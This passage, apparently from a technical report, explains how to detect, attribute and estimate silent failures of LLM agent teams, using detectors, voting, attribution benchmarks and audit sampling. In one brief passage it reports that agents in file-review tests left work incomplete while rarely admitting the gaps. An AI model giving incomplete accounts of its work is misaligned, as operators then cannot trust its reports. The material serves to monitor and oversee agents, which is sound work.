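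As an alternative, he trained XGBoost on the words in each τ²-bench run. Its AUROC depended heavily on how new the test runs were:

| Test runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random runs, including other attempts at the training tasks | 0.94 |
| Runs on tasks it had not seen | 0.83 |
| Airline runs after training on retail, or the reverse | 0.67 |

The drop casts further doubt on the IBM results. Pathak and colleagues ran nine versions of each stock-market request and don't mention keeping them together when they split the data, so their detectors may have been trained on other versions of the test requests.

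In Advani's study, the classifier detects false successes substantially better than the best judge, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.640 on the judge's sample. The study also reports that the classifier catches four to eight times as many false successes for the same number of flags, but that comparison is less fair because the two were tested on different mixes of runs. The published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. If 45 of 100 runs are false successes, a detector that flags ten runs can catch at most 22% of them. The judge caught 13%, while the classifier caught 72% in a test where it could have caught all of them.

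The judges all date from 2024 or 2025, and a current model might do better. FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, caught most unfaithful claims, but it checked single claims, not whole tasks. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge, which caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of good runs. The judge caught every run where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of runs where the agent had received corrupted content. The shop's misleading search result is closer to corrupted content than to goal drift.

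### Giving the checker more evidence

A judge that reads only the transcript depends on what the agent looked up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of agent teams and finds that most of the records contained evidence that could have stopped the run but that the agents had not used. The study concludes that the most useful controls read evidence the agent ignored and check the agent's beliefs against the environment. AI tools helped annotate the runs, and the researchers left comparison with human annotation to others.

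In tests of agents that operate a computer, direct checks of the environment do better than model judges. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the state of each application agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that explores the environment itself before giving a verdict. On OSWorld, it accepted 14% of failed runs as successes, compared with 28% for an ordinary judge. It gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, which would then need human review.

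Some checks need no model. Dubey gave agents tasks that ended in a total, then recalculated each total from the tool results the agent had received. This caught 60% of the failures and wrongly flagged none of 63 good runs. Also checking that the agent had made every required call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. With no false alarms in 63 runs, the underlying false alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the 3/*n* rule. These checks also work only when the operator knows in advance which calls a task requires.

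### When failures are rare

Most of these tests contained far more failures than a working system would. Suppose that a team of agents completes 10,000 runs and 200 of them (2%) fail silently. A detector catches 60% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Successful runs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
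| All runs | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 1,100 alarms (11%) are real failures. At ten minutes each, an expert would need 183 hours to check them all, or about an hour and a half per failure found. That is still far better than checking runs at random, which would find about 22 failures in 1,100 runs and take more than eight hours per failure.

The rates in this example are realistic. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a model that checked finished retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The table applies the rates measured for several detectors to a workload in which 2% of runs fail:

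| Detector | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final check in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | 61% | 17% | 7% |
| SVDD on the writing team, Pathak and colleagues | 98% | 24% | 8% |
| Combined detector, Naagarajan and Streif | 63% | 10% | 11% |
| Gemini judge, Dubey | 55% | 5% | 18% |
| Combined detector with a stricter cut-off, Naagarajan and Streif | 58% | 5% | 19% |

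The combined detector uses tool errors and text similarity as well as activations. SVDD catches nearly every anomaly and is 90% accurate in its own test, but more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false here. This calculation assumes that each detector keeps its measured rates on a new workload, which is optimistic because some of them transfer badly.

When failures are rare, lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising sensitivity. If the detector in the example caught every failure but still flagged 10% of good runs, only 17% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real while it caught 60% of failures, it could flag at most about 1.2% of good runs.

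### What a detector is good for

These detectors are good enough to use for choosing which runs a person should check first. An operator with time for 100 checks a day will find more failures among the highest-scoring runs than in a random sample. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend using detectors to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. They warn that a company could use a cheap detector to quietly discard failed runs, so they want its alerts kept in the audit trail.

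A detector should not approve runs by itself, because the 8,900 unflagged runs in the example still contain 80 failures. The number of alarms also does not show how often the agents fail, since a team with no failures would set off 1,000 alarms in 10,000 runs. The expert should therefore still spend some time reviewing random runs. A single alarm about the shop's researcher would be a poor reason to give its searches to another agent, because about nine in ten such alarms are false.

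### What it takes to read activations

To use an activation detector, a deployer has to run the model on software that exposes its internal state, which usually requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes another detector of this type and notes that it does not directly work with closed services that return only text or token probabilities. A company that uses GPT or Claude through such a service would therefore need the provider to run the detector. Providers can run detectors on their own models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers activation monitors for Google's, but the earlier work it discusses looks for misuse and deception rather than failed tasks.

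Scoring a run in SILENT-Bench took about a millisecond or less on one processor core, because the agent had already computed the activations. The deployer needs some reference runs that are known to have succeeded, which requires an oracle for at least those runs. In one test the detector did almost as well with five reference runs as with 21, and it still performed well when about 30% of the reference runs were actually failures.

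The reference runs have to match the agent being monitored. Dubey tested a monitor that reads traces instead of activations. When it learned from good runs of a Qwen model, it flagged 75% of a Llama model's good runs, and its AUROC was 0.527. When it learned from the Llama model's own good runs, its AUROC was 0.885. A team of agents would probably need separate reference runs for each agent, but SILENT-Bench did not test teams.

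The shop rents its models, so it can't read their activations. It could instead add a rule that any brand search with no results is repeated with other spellings before the researcher's note reaches the writer. Repeating the search this way would have turned up the Vortex Labs card.

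## From one agent's failures to the team's, and back

The shop's customers see only what the whole team delivers, so the operator has to derive the team's failure rate from those of its agents. When the team fails, the operator has to work backwards to decide which agent to repair.

### Five agents in a row

Suppose the shop adds a translator, so that five agents work on each request one after another, and each gets its own part right 98% of the time. If the team needs all five to succeed, their failures are independent and nobody repairs an earlier mistake, the team's success rate is

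0.98⁵ = 0.904

The team fails on 9.6% of requests, nearly five times as often as any one of its agents.

Dropping the assumption of independence could not make this result much worse. The team would fail most often, 10% of the time, if no two agents ever failed on the same request. In a chain, overlapping failures lower that rate, to as little as 2% if all five agents always fail on the same requests.

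The assumption that nobody repairs a mistake matters more. A later agent masks an error when it corrects the error or cancels its effect. Suppose the checker comes last, corrects 60% of the wrong replies it receives, and spoils 2% of the correct ones. The four agents before it produce a wrong reply to 7.8% of requests. After the check, about 3.1% of requests still have a wrong reply. The checker spoils another 1.8%, so the team fails on about 5% of requests.

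If no one masks an error, it propagates, meaning that later agents build on it. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that it may also change as it spreads, so that the final mistake looks nothing like the first. In the shop, a wrong note about stock could become a recommendation to buy an unsuitable card from another brand.

Because errors propagate, an operator who combines the agents' failure rates must use each agent's rate on correct input. In the earlier example, the writer's failure rate rose from 2% on correct notes to 6.7% inside the team. That 6.7% is already the failure rate of the researcher and writer together, so combining it with the researcher's own 5% would count the same errors twice and give about 11%.

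### Three agents and a vote

Engineers often protect a critical part by running three copies of it and taking the majority answer. Suppose the shop runs three researchers that each fail on 10% of searches. The vote fails when at least two of them fail. If their failures are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The first term covers the three ways exactly two researchers can fail, and the second covers the case where all three do. The vote reduces the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%.

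This assumes that the voter itself never fails. The voter is the program or model that compares the answers, and it might treat two spellings of the same product as different answers, for example. If it fails on 5% of searches, the team's failure rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077

Adding more researchers can't bring this below 5%, because every answer still goes through the same voter.

The researchers may also fail together on the same task because of a single fault, which is called a common-cause failure. If all three search the same catalogue for "Vortex Labs" with a space, they all get an empty result, and the vote is unanimous but wrong. Copies of an agent can't correct an error they all receive from an earlier stage, such as a garbled request from the orchestrator. Agents that use different models may also fail together, since they may share prompts and training data.

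Tunctürk and colleagues calculate the effect with a standard method from safety engineering that splits each agent's failures into a shared part and a private part. Suppose half of each researcher's failures have a shared cause:

1. The shared cause strikes on 5% of searches and defeats all three researchers.
2. On the other 95% of searches, each researcher must still fail often enough to reach 10% overall. Its private failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or 5.3%.
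3. At that rate, at least two of the three fail independently on 0.8% of the remaining searches.
4. The team's failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or 5.8%.

| Arrangement | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One researcher | 10% |
| Three independent researchers, perfect voter | 2.8% |
| Half of failures shared, perfect voter | 5.8% |
| Independent researchers, voter fails on 5% | 7.7% |
| Half of failures shared, voter fails on 5% | 10.5% |

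With both problems, the shop would pay for three researchers and a voter and do slightly worse than with one researcher.

The method also assumes that a shared cause always makes all three researchers fail. If each pair of researchers failed together on a different 5% of searches, each researcher would still fail on 10%, but the vote would fail on 15%. But the calculation counts two failures as a failed vote even when the two wrong answers differ. In that case the voter finds no majority and can pass the task to a person, so the failure is no longer silent.

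### Voting on chemical hazards

In their nine-substance chemical test, Tunctürk and colleagues also had the three models vote. They excluded three of the 270 calls, which had failed because of server errors. The voter then kept each hazard code that a majority of the available models had reported.

The table gives two estimates for each arrangement, both assuming that 80% of substances in real use have several hazard statements. The first treats every run as a separate piece of evidence, and the second treats every substance as one:

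| | Failure rate, by run | Failure rate, by substance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6–6.2% | 4.8–40.7% |
| Vote, estimated from the actual votes | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32.2% |

Measured by run, voting was far better than the weakest model and better than the middle one, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, while the vote made one. An operator deciding whether to pay for a vote should therefore compare it with the best single agent available rather than the average, as the researchers recommend.

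The intervals show how far the estimate moves when the researchers change their starting assumptions about the models. They don't account for chance variation in which substances were tested, so the interval for Qwen is less than four points wide even though it rests on nine pages. When calculated by substance, all the intervals for the vote overlap with the one for GPT-5-mini. The last figure in the table counts a substance as failed if most of its ten votes were wrong, which happened for none of the substances. If one wrong vote is enough, the interval becomes 11.6–40.1%.

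Nine substances are also too few to tell us much about common causes. The vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by single models, because Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run. If their failures had been independent, both would have been expected to fail in about three runs. But Gemini failed on only one substance and Qwen on only three others, out of seven with several hazard statements. If each model's difficult substances were drawn independently and at random from those seven, the two sets would not overlap 57% of the time.

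The researchers report that, with a perfect voter, changing the shared part of the failures from none to all raised the upper end of the calculated interval only from 6.1% to 7.1%. This small increase can understate the risk from shared failures, because the formula takes the shared part from the failures of the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, which had almost none. The formula can't represent a page that Gemini and Qwen both misread but GPT-5-mini reads correctly. If Gemini's failures had all fallen on pages that Qwen also misread, the vote would have failed about 8% of the time, no better than Gemini alone.

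The one wrong vote happened after a server error caused a call to Gemini to fail. That left two models, and the rule then required both to agree. Qwen omitted a hazard code for acetone, so the code was left out of the combined result. The researchers' calculation had not included this two-model fallback. They recommend testing the combining rule like any other component, including what it does when an agent is missing.

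### Blaming an agent by repairing it

Attribution means naming the agent or step that caused a team's failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it by counterfactual repair, which asks what would have happened if one agent had acted correctly:

1. Take a failed run and choose one mistaken step.
2. Keep everything before that step and replace the step with a correct one.
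3. Let the later steps adjust to the change.
4. If the run would now succeed, the mistake is a decisive error.
5. If a run has several decisive errors, blame the earliest.

In the shop's run, the researcher could have tried another spelling. Suppose the checker also had access to the catalogue and was supposed to look up every brand. Correcting either agent would have prevented the wrong answer, so both made a decisive error. Under the fifth rule, the label goes to the researcher because it acted first. This gives each run a single label, but it doesn't establish that the researcher was more at fault or would be easier to fix. An operator relying on the label could miss that adding a catalogue lookup to the checker would take only an hour.

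The definition works less well when a run contains two separate mistakes, each enough to ruin the task. Suppose the researcher wrongly reports that the card is out of stock and the writer quotes the wrong price. If the operator corrects only one of these mistakes, the other still makes the run fail, so under the definition neither agent made a decisive error. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the later steps are adjusted "to ensure correctness", which amounts to correcting the writer's mistake as well and blaming the researcher for both.

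This case is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study of 95 failed team runs, found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of them. In more than a third of its runs, then, the culprit an investigator picks may depend on how they interpret step 3.

### How well models find the culprit

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. The questions came from GAIA and AssistantBench, another set of web-research tasks.

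Three experts read the logs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels, which they discussed until they agreed. They judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the teams, so the benchmark measures agreement with expert opinion about untested corrections.

In 2025, the researchers tested three methods with GPT-4o. No single method exceeded 25.5% exact-step accuracy on the program-built teams or 8.8% on Magentic-One, while random guessing would have scored 19.1% and 4.2%. The 25.5% came from a test in which the model was given the correct answer to the original question. Without it, the best score on those teams was 16.6%, below random guessing. Naming the agent was easier, with a best accuracy of about 54%.

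Later methods try to reconstruct how information moved through the team. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of which earlier steps, mark suspicious steps, and trace what happened to each error. In one run, a web agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent compared it with another ranking, and the team answered that five films appeared on both lists, when the correct answer was six. The retrieved table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the method attributed the error to the comparison rather than to the retrieval or the final answer.

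Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. They then have a model judge which repair would have saved the run. Their method does not see the correct answer. The figures below cover all 184 runs, and those for Liao and colleagues combine their separate results for the two kinds of team:

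| Method | Model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log and name the culprit | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. When Deng and colleagues gave the whole log to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen3.8-Max, step accuracy was only 15–18%. The newer methods improve step accuracy much more than agent accuracy. An agent usually acts several times in a run, so a method can name the right agent at the wrong step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. Agent accuracy matters more to an operator who wants a failure rate for each agent, and even the best method in the table names the wrong agent in more than one run in four.

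Thorough attribution also takes more computation. In the original study, combining two methods used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading of the log and raised step accuracy on Magentic-One from 4.4% to 12.3%. *CoLFA* (2026) similarly argues that recent methods that search for suspicious steps and then verify them gain relatively little accuracy for the extra computation.

*ReCast* (2026) reports that the designers of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. They therefore know, without relying on expert opinion, that the inserted error changed the result. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step 80.3% of the time with GLM-5.2. Simply reading the whole log scored 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, including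 their mix of single agents and teams, but the size of that gap suggests that inserted errors are easier to find than the ones agents make by themselves.

Imperfect attribution can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed their method's diagnoses into a system that writes advice for an agent based on its past runs. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6–15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis. A diagnosis can help in this way even if it identifies a step next to the right one.

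### Always blaming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif, whose SILENT-Bench provided some of the detection results in the previous section, question what step accuracy measures. They compared attribution methods with rules that ignore a run's content, such as always naming the last step. In three of their five sets of customer-service runs, the last-step rule was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time and beat every method they tested. In the other two, it was correct 15% and 41% of the time.

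The rule does so well because of how the researchers labelled the runs. Most of the failures were omissions: the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a person while the task could still be completed. No action had ruined the task, so the researchers placed the failure label where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run.

They checked this by replaying the runs. After each step, they applied the remaining correct changes to a copy of the database and tested whether it could still reach the right final state. If a step made that state unreachable, they confirmed the step as decisive.

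| Customer-service runs | Failures | With a confirmed decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 154 | 56 (36%) |
| Retail | 442 | 10 (2%) |
| Both | 596 | 66 (11%) |

On a smaller set of 38 failures with a confirmed step, the position rules scored about 44%, hardly better than the 42.5% expected from random guessing.

The 530 failures outside the 11% may still have had a culprit. Naagarajan and Streif look for an action that made success impossible, whereas Zhang and colleagues look for one whose correction would have brought success. If an agent gives up too early, the task is still possible, so replay finds no decisive step. But correcting the decision to give up could have saved the run, so it may well count as a decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. In that case, the last-step rule correctly identifies where the agent failed but doesn't explain why it stopped.

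The share of failures in which replay confirmed a decisive step also varies greatly with the task. In τ²-bench runs, it was 63% for retail and 87% for telecom. For a coding agent, it was 8% when the repaired program had to pass its tests and 52% when the standard repair only had to stop fitting the agent's code. All the runs in SILENT-Bench came from single agents, so these shares are weak evidence about teams.

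The comparison with simple rules applies directly to Who&When, however:

| Exact-step accuracy | Program-built teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method, Zhang and colleagues | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best of always first, middle or last | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Best rule that always names the same step number | 26.0% | 13.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |

On program-built teams, none of the three original methods on its own beat a rule that always names the second step, and on Magentic-One all three did worse than always naming the last step. A combination of two methods reached 12.3%, roughly matching the last-step rule. Among later methods, Naagarajan and Streif found that six of ten published results clearly beat the best of the always-first, always-middle and always-last rules. One of these, RAFFLES, reached 51.6% on the program-built teams. Liao and colleagues present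 a slightly lower figure as the state of the art, but their comparison does not include RAFFLES.

Accepting near misses can hide the same problem. If a prediction within three steps of the label counts as correct, GLM-5.2 scores 68.5% by simply reading the log, and Deng and colleagues' method scores 71.7%. But the program-built teams' runs have at most ten steps, so a guess near the middle is within three steps of most steps in the run.

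### Where 95 team failures began

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looks for the origin of a failure, meaning the earliest fault whose effects reach the final failure, instead of its decisive step. It covers 95 runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from another public collection. Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record that included where the fault entered, which steps reused it, and whether anyone responded.

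Half of the faults appeared within the first 18% of the run, and the visible failure typically came after another 67% of the run. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (40 runs) and invented facts or results (25). In ten runs, the manager of a program-built team gave its agents a garbled or different task, so they never received the real question.

The origin often differed from the step that the human experts had blamed:

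| Origin compared with the experts' decisive step | Runs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40 |
| Earlier | 37 |
| Later | 11 |

When the origin was earlier, the plan usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the agents acted on it at the step the experts blamed. Correcting that later step might still have saved the run, so these cases don't contradict the experts. The 11 cases with a later origin are real disagreements. According to the study, the experts had usually picked a mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different mistake caused the failure.

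An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the fault, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but relied on the same false belief. In the shop, the researcher might respond to a warning by searching for "Vortex Labs" in another part of the catalogue, still with the mistaken space in the name.

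Restoring a saved state would often have failed for the same reason. By the study's assessment, returning the agents to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the team would probably have repeated it.

These findings come only from runs that failed. If an agent had noticed a fault and removed it, the team might have succeeded, which would have kept the run out of the sample. The study therefore shows what unsuccessful recovery looks like, but not how often recovery works. Its records also rely on the judgment of one AI model.

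A text search of all 184 Who&When runs, which does not depend on that judgment, showed that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The experts who labeled these 25 failures blamed the orchestrator for four and another agent, mostly the web surfer, for 21. An earlier mistake by the web surfer may have contributed to some of them. Still, an attribution method that matches the experts' labels will never attribute a failure to the software, and an operator who trusts it might replace the web surfer instead of addressing the content filter's rejections.

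### What a failure rate based on blame can mean

Dividing the number of failures attributed to an agent by the number of tasks gives a failure rate, but this rate differs from the agent's probability of failure on demand, even if every attribution is correct.

Suppose the shop's researcher writes 50 wrong notes in 1,000 tasks, and nothing else goes wrong unless the checker misses one of them. The operator then replaces the checker with a cheaper one:

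| | Original checker | Cheaper checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes from the researcher | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong notes the checker catches and corrects | 40 | 25 |
| Team failures | 10 | 25 |
| Failure rate based on blame, researcher | 1% | 2.5% |
| Failure rate based on blame, checker | 0% | 0% |

The researcher fails on 5% of tasks in both cases, but its blame-based failure rate rises from 1% to 2.5% when the checker gets worse. The checker's rate stays at zero because the researcher always makes the earlier mistake. An operator who looked only at the blame-based rates would conclude that the researcher had gotten worse and the new checker was fine.

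In practice, attribution adds its own errors. Suppose the researcher caused 80 of 100 team failures and the writer caused 20, and a method identifies the right agent 72% of the time and picks the other one the rest of the time. It will attribute about 63 failures to the researcher and 37 to the writer. The writer's share almost doubles, but the researcher still comes first. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that in the Magentic-One runs, all three of their methods identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors, despite poor accuracy on single runs. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one team in which one agent caused more failures than any other.

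A rate based on blame is therefore best read as the share of tasks that the team would have completed if this agent had acted correctly, given the other agents and the rule for choosing between culprits. The rate can help an operator decide what to repair first. If attribution is accurate, it is also a lower limit on how often the agent fails, because every run blamed on the agent contains a real mistake by it, while its other mistakes are masked or blamed on an earlier agent. At the attribution error rates in current benchmarks, even that limit is unreliable, as the writer's 37 failures show.

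To decide whether another agent should take over the searches, the shop needs the researcher's 5%, not the 1% or the 2.5%. It can estimate that rate by checking a random sample of the researcher's notes against the catalogue, including notes from runs where the customer got a correct answer.

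## Estimating failure rates when some failures go unreported

An operator who has no time for random checks can still count the failures that someone reports. Such a count can mislead, for a reason that follows from two premises:

1. The recorded failure rate is the true failure rate multiplied by the chance that someone notices and records a failure.
2. That chance differs between agents and changes over time.

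When some failures go unreported, an agent's recorded failure rate is lower than its true rate, as long as nobody records a success as a failure. An agent with a lower recorded rate than another may therefore fail more often, because a larger share of its failures may go unreported.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 5% | 10% |
| Share of failures that surface | 90% | 20% |
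| Recorded failure rate | 4.5% | 2% |

Agent A's mistakes might stop an order from going through, while agent B answers questions whose answers customers can't check. An operator who moved work from A to B based on these records would double the failure rate.

In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, counting only reported failures would reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-5.6 Luna's reviews were incomplete more often than Claude Opus 5's (78% against 61%), but an operator who counted only the reviews in which an agent admitted a gap would record failure rates of 3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 25% for Claude Opus 5.

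Two agents that do the same work under the same checks will often have similar reporting rates, in which case the records rank them correctly. An operator can calculate how large a difference in reporting rates would reverse the ranking. In the example, agent A's recorded failure rate is 2.25 times agent B's, so A is worse unless its failures are more than 2.25 times as likely to be reported as B's. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar analysis for public incident data, with bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

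The second premise also affects comparisons over time. If the shop starts reading its traces more closely and catches 50% of agent B's failures instead of 20%, B's recorded failure rate rises from 2% to 5% although the agent hasn't changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes this problem in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and their criteria may change between reports.

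### Runs that drop out of the count

Some runs never get a verdict, and the recorded failure rate depends on how the operator counts them. *CARE* (2026) describes a process for reviewing customer-service agents in production. The process reports a "confirmed-bad rate", which is the number of confirmed failures divided by all cases. Cases without a clear verdict stay in the total but count as neither failures nor successes. Suppose that 1,000 cases include 30 confirmed failures, 870 confirmed successes and 100 without a verdict. The confirmed-bad rate is 3%, but the true failure rate could be as high as 13%.

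*CARE* calls its rate a lower bound, which is correct as long as the confirmed failures are real. But lower bounds can't rank two agents. If agent A fails at least 4.5% of the time and agent B at least 2%, B could still fail more often. *CARE* therefore compares versions of an agent by running them on a fixed set of cases instead of using the live rate.

Leaving unfinished runs out of the total makes an agent look better. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), which tests agents that use a calculator, the model nemotron-3-ultra was correct in 83.1% of all runs but in 95.3% of those that produced an answer. It reached the step limit in 79 runs and stopped without an answer in 49. For a Mistral model in the same study, 34% of runs ended in a server error, and the reported results cover only the other 66%. Excluding server errors makes sense when measuring the model's ability,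 but users still get no answer when those errors occur.

### Checking a random sample of the rest

Suppose a team completes 10,000 runs, 800 of them fail, and the operator knows about 260. The recorded failure rate is 2.6%. To estimate the rest, the operator can take an audit sample, a set of randomly chosen runs that someone checks against the oracle whether or not anything looked wrong:

1. The operator sets aside the 260 known failures, which leaves 9,740 runs.
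2. An expert checks 400 of these at random and finds 22 failures, or 5.5%.
3. If 5.5% of all 9,740 runs failed, there are about 536 unreported failures.
4. Adding the 260 known failures gives 796, or about 8% of the 10,000 runs.

The margin of error on the 5.5% is

1.96 × √(0.055 × 0.945 ÷ 400) = 0.022

Between about 3.3% and 7.7% of the unreported runs therefore failed, so the overall failure rate is between 5.8% and 10.1%, more than twice the recorded rate.

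The 400 checks take 67 hours at ten minutes each, and halving the margin of error would take 1,600 checks. The total number of runs hardly matters, since 400 random checks out of 100,000 runs would give almost the same margin.

Comparing agents takes more work because each needs its own sample. With 100 random runs from each, the operator would rank agents A and B from the first example correctly about 89% of the time. The operator would need about 430 runs from each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

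An audit with very few runs can miss a high failure rate. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested how often agents cause damage while doing routine business tasks, such as closing a case or changing a contract price. On many tasks it found no damage in eight runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 36.9%. On one task, a change request, the agent caused damage in four of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no damage seven times out of eight.

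The sample must also be random. An expert who picks runs that look odd will find a larger share of failures than the workload contains, and one who picks runs that are easy to check will probably find a smaller share. The expert must also use the oracle, because someone who only reread the shop's reply about the Vortex Labs card would mark it as correct.

### Correcting a detector's count

Detectors can check every run cheaply, but they miss some failures and flag some successes. If the operator knows how often each happens, a formula can correct the count. It uses specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The share of runs that a detector flags is

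flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true failure rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The detector in the earlier example of rare failures had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and it flagged 1,100 of 10,000 runs, or 11%. The formula recovers the true failure rate of 2%, which is (0.11 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.90 − 1). The raw share of flagged runs was more than five times the true rate.

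Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it directly in terms of a failure rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction for judge errors on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It estimated how often each of six models wins, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors. Over 100 random splits of the data, the judge's uncorrected win rates were clearly biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true value 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points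 wide.

The correction needs human labels, and an operator could use the same labels to estimate the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a judge improves on that direct estimate. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on failed and successful runs must be right about 94% of the time if 8% of runs fail, and about 98% of the time if 2% fail. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna was right 81.56% of the time when it labelled agent sessions as failed or successful.

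Small errors in the measured specificity matter most when the counted event is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The judge wrongly matched three of 94 pairs that people considered different, so its false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. If such a judge matched 5% of pairs, the corrected rate could be from zero to 5%. The study's intervals include this uncertainty, but the study assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant across 65,704 pairs.

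### When the detector's error rates drift

That assumption often fails for agents, because a new model, prompt or type of request can change how often a detector is wrong. The table continues the example with a true failure rate of 2%. In each row, the operator still assumes a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%:

| What changed | Flagged rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0% | 2.0% |
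| False-positive rate rose to 12% | 13.0% | 5.9% |
| False-positive rate fell to 8% | 9.0% | −1.9% |
| Sensitivity fell to 30% | 10.4% | 0.8% |

The agent's failure rate is the same in every row. A two-point change in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by almost four points, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.5 here. With a worse detector, the divisor is smaller and the same change has a larger effect.

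Real drift can be much larger. Dubey ran agents at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, without readjusting the monitors. In this small test, the monitors wrongly flagged 36% of good runs. If the detector in the table drifted that far, the operator would estimate a failure rate of 53% when the true rate was 2%.

The correction can also make a comparison between two models worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was really the better model by 4.8 percentage points:

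| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

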